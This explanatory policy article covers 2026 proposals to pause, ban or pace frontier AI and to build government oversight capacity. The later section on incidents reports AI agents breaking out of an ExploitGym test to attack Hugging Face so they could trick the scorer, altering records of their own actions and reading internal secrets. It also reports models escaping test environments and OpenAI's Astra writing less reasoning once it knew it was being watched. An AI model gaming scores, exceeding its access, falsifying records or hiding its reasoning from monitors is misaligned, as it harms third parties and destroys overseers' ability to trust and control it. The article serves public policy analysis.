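# Pausing Advanced AI Development and Building a Government Scientific Corps to Oversee It

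## What is being proposed, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves from month to month, while governments need years to pass laws, write rules under them and hire people who understand the technology. Critics have proposed two ways to close this gap. One is to slow or stop work on the most capable AI systems until safety research and law have caught up. The other is to help government act faster by giving it a scientific corps, a standing body of technical experts employed by the government and available to its regulators. The term "scientific corps" describes a range of staffing proposals, and no single plan of that name dominates the debate. Small versions already exist in the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, government offices that test new models.

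"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said at a Washington panel in December 2026. He was objecting to a clause in a federal bill that would keep states from regulating AI for that long, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Recent American lawmaking partly supports his concern about speed. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. But governments can move quickly when they use powers they already hold. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced two of the world's most capable models offline with a single directive (discussed below). So governments lag mostly in passing new statutes and building expertise, rather than in everything they do.

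### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. Developers build these models in stages, and what a law can achieve depends heavily on which stage it regulates.

Pretraining comes first. The developer starts with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a large part of the public internet and whatever other data the developer can get. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is rather poor at following instructions.

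Reinforcement learning then makes the pretrained network useful. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, fixing a bug in a program or completing a long job with software tools, and an automatic check, a human rater or another model scores each attempt. Training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers can repeat this stage on the same pretrained network and make a model much more capable without any new pretraining, so a law that stopped only pretraining would still allow such gains.

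Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, but the results still improve if the developer uses more computation on each request and lets the model reason for longer. Developers use new models internally well before the public sees them, partly to write code and run experiments for the next model. If AI systems came to develop more capable successors in this way, that would be recursive self-improvement (RSI), which in its full form happens without human involvement. Much of the worry about the pace of AI development is about this loop.

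Legislators who want to write "large training run" into a statute usually count FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers use for decimals. A common estimate for the pretraining of today's language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters in use for each fragment of text, and D the number of fragments in the training data. (The 6 is roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.) A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of text comes to about 10^26 operations. With 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would take about 29 days.

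The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would use that figure of 10^26 operations as a legal threshold and cover only developers who train models above it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers can calculate whether a model will exceed such a threshold before they train it. But the threshold measures the computation used in training rather than the model's capability. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, and a threshold that covers only the most advanced models this year may later cover ordinary ones or miss small, dangerous ones.

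A government could step in at any of several points along this line:

- Before pretraining, by requiring a licence or a risk assessment, or by forbidding runs above a compute threshold.
- During training, by inspecting the run and stopping it if tests turn up a dangerous capability.
- Before internal use, when the model is finished but nobody has yet put it to work on its successor.
- Before release, by testing the model and blocking it if it fails.
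- After release, by ordering the developer to withdraw it.

Earlier interventions can prevent more, but they are made with less knowledge of the model, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The US government has so far acted only at the last two points, and at the earlier of these only by invitation.

### Moratorium, ban and pacing

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt to a defined activity, here the training or development of AI beyond a stated level. It ends either on a set date or when an exit condition is met, meaning something that must be true before work may resume. A ban is a prohibition with no set end. The two overlap in practice, because some proposed bans could be lifted on stated conditions, and a pause whose exit condition nobody can meet is effectively a ban. Some bills combine them. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the Ban Artificial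 Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and temporarily pause advanced development until federal regulation is in place.

Such bans target artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Bills and draft treaties define ASI differently.

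Pacing means slowing capability gains without stopping them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, popularized the term. In essays from September and November 2026, he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but, according to Common Dreams, suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. This would briefly pause one use of each new model. Whether it would slow the field much depends on how much time would have passed between models anyway.

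People also say "pause" without specifying whether they mean pausing the release of models or their training. A company that pauses a release can go on training the model and using it in-house. Holding back the release helps a lot if the danger is that criminals will use the model to break into banks. It does nothing to stop the developer from losing control of the model, or the model from accelerating AI research inside the company, and it keeps outsiders from seeing what the model can do. A pause in training stops work on new models but leaves everything already on the market available, including to criminals.

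The Commerce Department's intervention in June 2026 halted access to finished models. According to Tech Policy Press, the department used export control law on June 12 to order Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could jailbreak the models, meaning talk them past their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, and the company planned to begin restoring access on July 1. The episode shows that Washington can stop the use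 of a frontier model under existing law, but it is weak evidence about a training pause, because the order restricted who could use two models and did not address whether Anthropic could build the next one.

### The other moratorium, on state laws

In American debates, "moratorium" also refers to a ten-year pause on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. It would have restrained state legislatures while allowing developers to continue their work. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

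The Trump administration has since looked for other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue over these laws, and cut off states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever they conflict. Lawyers call this preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out that none of these moves is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state law without one.

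Supporters of preemption want consistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the December panel that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state requirements burden small firms most. His group's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The bill count is more useful than the savings estimate, because most of the estimated savings are tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions.

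Opinion in Washington has lately moved towards a compromise called floor preemption, in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, published an outline on November 19 that would rewrite the bill to take this approach. Three days later, the National Governors Association called for a national framework. According to PYMNTS, in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the federal government would handle national and international risks, while states would handle the uses of AI in fields they already oversee.

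Whether to pause development is a separate question. Congress could halt large training runs and forbid state AI laws in the same bill, or do neither.

### The position in December 2026

No country appears to have a binding pause on training frontier models. The European Union comes closest to binding control. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents (Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026). A company that meets these requirements may train a model of any size.

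The White House opposes a pause. Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and believes its development cannot be slowed, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. He has been wary even of mild measures. In late May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on voluntary model-sharing because he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

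Trump signed a very similar text on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. Under the version in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. Geo News reported that an early draft had allowed up to 90 days and that companies had asked for 14. The arrangement is voluntary, and under one clause it cannot be read as authorising mandatory licences or permits. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The order's only hiring instruction is to expand the recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through an existing programme, the US Tech Force.

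The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that developers could decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order came with no new money. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it addresses any of these concerns.

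In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It is also voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump calls it morally binding. The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

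The federal body in charge is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4 with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated job is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America keeps its lead. None of the three is a scientist, and a coordinating group of senior officials is not a scientific corps, although it could in principle direct one. The name can also mislead, because the administration seems to use "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, while Sanders and Casar mean systems beyond human ability. The Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's and, among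 other tasks, advise on legislation that would promote the technology "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, having won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 in the November midterms. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is much less clear what the new majority will do about AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. The new version of Trahan's bill, which has the most momentum, would require disclosure and audits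 of recursive self-improvement, whereas a pause would stop it.

Even a Congress that wanted a pause would have trouble enacting one. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump can veto whatever passes until his term ends in January 2029, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for a binding federal pause, it would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

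## What would each moratorium proposal stop?

The current proposals would stop very different things. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, but companies could still train models in all the existing ones. In September he and Casar proposed to halt the training itself. Amodei and the heads of OpenAI do not want a general halt, though under some of their ideas a regulator or an industry standard could hold back a particular model.

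### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, more than 1,000 scientists and business leaders signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signers included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The labs kept training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

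The signatories offered no way to measure "more powerful", and a lab cannot test a model's abilities before training it. A lab could therefore have broken the pause by accident, or evaded it by training a smaller, better-designed model and claiming that it was less powerful than GPT-4. The signatories also set no conditions to be met by the end of the six months.

In the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other technology leaders called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. They named nobody to judge whether these conditions had been met.

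The prohibition on superintelligence would ban the end product but not the intermediate models that lead to it. A company could comply for years while training better and better models, until one of them was superintelligent. Whether the company had been "developing superintelligence" all that time would depend on its intentions as much as on the models it trained.

### Halting the data centres

Sanders quoted both appeals in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, which he introduced on March 25. He had announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill is aimed at the supply of computation. From the day it became law, nobody could begin or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade an existing one. A facility under common ownership on one site, or on connected sites, would count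 as an AI data centre if it met either of these tests:

- It develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase with no definition in the bill.
- It has a peak power of more than 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

The power test does not mention AI, so a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting could fall under the moratorium too.

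Training would continue in existing data centers, which are more than enough to produce powerful models. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site can run roughly 14,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, they would perform 10^25 operations in about 20 days, and companies already run sites many times larger. The moratorium would start to limit training later, when developers wanted more computation than existing data centers could supply. How soon that happened would depend partly on whether replacing old chips with new ones counts as an upgrade, which the bill leaves unclear.

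The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or taking subsidies, and require them to create union jobs and win the consent of the communities around them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly, so that a builder could not argue in court that the conditions had been met. Much of the list has little to do with controlling dangerous AI. A future Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because no Congress can bind its successors.

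The energy secretary would enforce the halt and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill contains no fines or prison terms. To keep the industry from moving abroad, the commerce secretary would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws covering everything on Sanders's list, so the ban would come close to a worldwide embargo on American AI hardware.

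The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### Banning superintelligence

The scope of the permanent ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The sponsors changed that definition between announcing the bill on September 3 and introducing it on September 23.

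*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from September 3, set a low bar for superintelligence. The term covered AI that could "match or exceed" people at mental work in a wide range of fields, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

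The definition was narrower by September 23. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints that day's press release, which defines superintelligence as AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains. The release drops the phrase about easy modification, and AI would now have to be capable of overthrowing the federal government, not just undermining it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar test in the bill itself, which covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

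The earlier wording could plausibly cover products already on the market. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company's Astra model, released on September 3, could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so such a system would "match" humans almost by definition. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would also be candidates. If the comparison is with an average adult, even older chatbots might qualify, since they translate, summarise and write simple programs better than most people can. The new agency's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, so a regulator who read the earlier wording broadly could have ordered OpenAI to destroy its main product.

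Brockman's remark would not be enough under the later wording, which requires a system to exceed people rather than equal them. Whether Astra exceeds people in most domains depends on which people it is compared with. Probably no existing system beats the best specialists in most fields. If the comparison is with an average adult, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that Astra qualifies, and could quote Amodei's (2026) statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Neither wording specifies which comparison applies. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and defendants facing long prison terms would surely ask them to.

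Another part of the bill may matter more for today's models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for regulators to watch for. If Roll Call is right, the ban would affect much of the current industry, because the best models can already deceive people. Casar also suggested an outright ban in the press release, saying the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans.

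### The pause inside the Ban Act

The pause would start at once and cover work on advanced AI systems, which Stan reports are those trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and a cluster of 100,000 chips running at the speed assumed above would pass it in just under three days. The pause would therefore also cover developers some way behind the leading companies. It would not cover most specialised systems, such as models that predict protein shapes, because they usually need far less computation. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

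Because the pause covers work on these systems in general, it would presumably stop further reinforcement learning on existing models as well as new pretraining. The 2023 letter was less clear about this, since a lab could have said it was only improving a model it had already trained.

The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would depend partly on how fast the government could hire people who understand the technology. A president could end the pause early by filling the posts quickly and approving minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. A board of experts would give the department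 independent scientific advice.

The penalties cover attempts to evade the rules as well as violations. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, give up its corporate charter and permanently stop doing business.

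Several employees of the companies that the bill would restrict have backed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, also endorsed a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, is also worried about superintelligence. He praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted a more measured approach.

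The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. It was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress and, like the data centre bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

Some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar would have the new department work with the State Department on treaties to ban superintelligence worldwide, and their plan would also use export controls. In September, civil-society groups went further and called for a moratorium that would be global from the start. The same month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A global halt would also need a way for countries to check one another's compliance, and the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group,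 tries to provide one.

### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety and compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to refusing to bolt on a rocket engine that nobody can switch off. On this reading, the signatories want better chatbots and medical AI but not superintelligence in 2027. Another commenter in the post liked the idea but said he did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

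*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He conceded that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. But he did not want to wait for new laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*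 quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him that the development of frontier AI should be paced.

By the end of November Amodei was asking for a law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it would rest on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out in detail:

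1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
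3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give independent experts access close to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing by capability.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computation. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency such as CAISI and suggests no values himself.

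Amodei favours floor preemption in most areas, and companies that followed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He argues that compliance has to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger the public.

The waiting period is the most precise of the five, but it would delay the next model by less than 60 to 90 days, because the company could go on working with its older model in the meantime. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a company completes research at a rate of *a* units a day with its old model and *b* units a day with the new one. If it has to wait *w* days before it can use the new model, its next model arrives later by

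delay = w × (1 − a/b)

A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the next model by about 5 to 8 days if the new model speeds up research by a tenth, 30 to 45 days if it doubles the pace, and 48 to 72 days if it makes research five times faster. The rule would therefore barely slow ordinary progress. It would cause the longest delays when models were speeding up their own development most, which is the situation Amodei fears. Even then, the delay could not be longer than the wait itself unless the agency extended the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

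A regulator could use principles two and five to stop a training run altogether, which goes further than the word "pacing" suggests. They differ from the Ban Act mainly in what happens when the government does nothing. The Ban Act keeps advanced development stopped until the new department is ready, while Amodei's law lets it continue until an agency objects. An agency without enough experts would therefore delay companies under the Ban Act but let them proceed under Amodei's law.

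thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with the principles but doubts that the first two have teeth. A company that wanted to could write a risk assessment that met the law and revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, a California AI safety law, alongside the policy it sets for itself. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. In February 2026 Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. In November he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, and the two remarks leave it unclear whether he would accept a full stop that included China.

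### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, hours after Amodei's proposal. They propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that shares its makers' goals, if it were far beyond human understanding.

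They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ, and use other tests alongside it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the text has N fragments and the model gave the fragment that actually came next a probability of p₁, then p₂, and so on, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely options each time.

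Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal or industry threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing the score that is supposed to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores over time, but outsiders cannot check them because OpenAI calculates them with internal code.

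Altman and Brockman's proposal would stop nothing at present, because they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. For the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. They rely on shared standards and give governments no specific role. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei's proposal is more developed, since it specifies who could block a model and at which stages.

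The table compares the proposals that specify something to stop or hold back.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs failed to act | The passage of time |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set end | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
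| Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | No set end | Energy secretary; commerce secretary for exports | Laws on AI approval, workers and data centres, one of which expressly ends the halt |
| Ban Act, September 2026: ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | New Department of AI | Nothing short of repeal |
| Ban Act, September 2026: pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | No set end | New Department of AI | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
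| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work | 60 to 90 days, or longer if extended | A qualified agency | The passage of time |
| Amodei, November 2026: capability thresholds | Training or deployment of models whose safety lags behind their capability | No set end | A qualified agency | Matching improvements in safety |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past each capability threshold | No set end | Nobody named | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

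## Is the case for a pause sound?

Most advocates of a pause rely on the same short argument:

1. AI capability is outrunning the work that keeps AI safe.
2. Some of the harm that powerful AI could do is irreversible.
3. Researchers, companies and governments could use extra time to reduce the risk.
4. So they should halt advanced development until they have done that.

The premises support buying time by any means that works, including pacing development, so they don't by themselves justify a halt. An advocate of a halt also has to argue that gentler measures would buy too little time. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) does this by analogy in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. The driver should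 stop if the edge is near and nobody can see it, but whether AI developers are in that position depends on whether the premises are true.

### Is capability outrunning safety work?

Nobody can directly measure the gap between AI capability and safety, because there is no common scale for the two. The best evidence of the gap is a series of incidents in 2026. The worst came in July, when AI agents (models that use software tools and act on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets.

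OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Some of the problems may have been impossible. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the groups identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems, and they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also altered records of their own actions.

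The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed the chance to stop them. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

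Much of this looks like carelessness. People saw the warnings and did not act on them, and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. A company could fix both problems without a pause. But OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. In one training run, the scoring system had rewarded agents for getting around broken tools by exploiting their surroundings, which made them more likely to do it again. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

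Other companies had milder versions of the same problem. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from outside test environments and got into the real systems of three organisations, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up gave it internet access. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that its models will go off the rails from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Joe Benton, who left the company's safety team around then, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

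The most direct evidence that safety work is falling behind comes from the testing of OpenAI's Astra model, described in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from a careers advice group. Astra recognised that it was being tested around half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, it wrote much less reasoning. The testers reportedly told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A security team learns less from a test that the model recognises than from a breach. The premise therefore looks sound for the most capable agents, though a few months of incidents cannot show that the gap will keep growing.

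### Which harms are irreversible?

The July breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The case for irreversible harm is an extrapolation from that breach. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for either figure. People could reverse some of that damage by rebuilding computers, but they could not reverse deaths from an engineered disease or a permanent loss of human control.

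Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. In surveys covering more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of outcomes roughly that severe at 10 per cent or more, while the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent. These are opinions, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the 2023 letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse of AI. The intrusions of 2026 weaken that objection because they actually happened, but they fell far short of catastrophe.

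The case for a pause can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the chance is high enough to outweigh the drawbacks of pausing and there is a reason to act before there is proof. The reason is that a catastrophe would be irreversible, and conclusive evidence might not come until it happens. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July breach a major warning shot and possibly the last.

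### Could anyone use the time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He thinks an extra year or two could go into alignment, testing, better day-to-day operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

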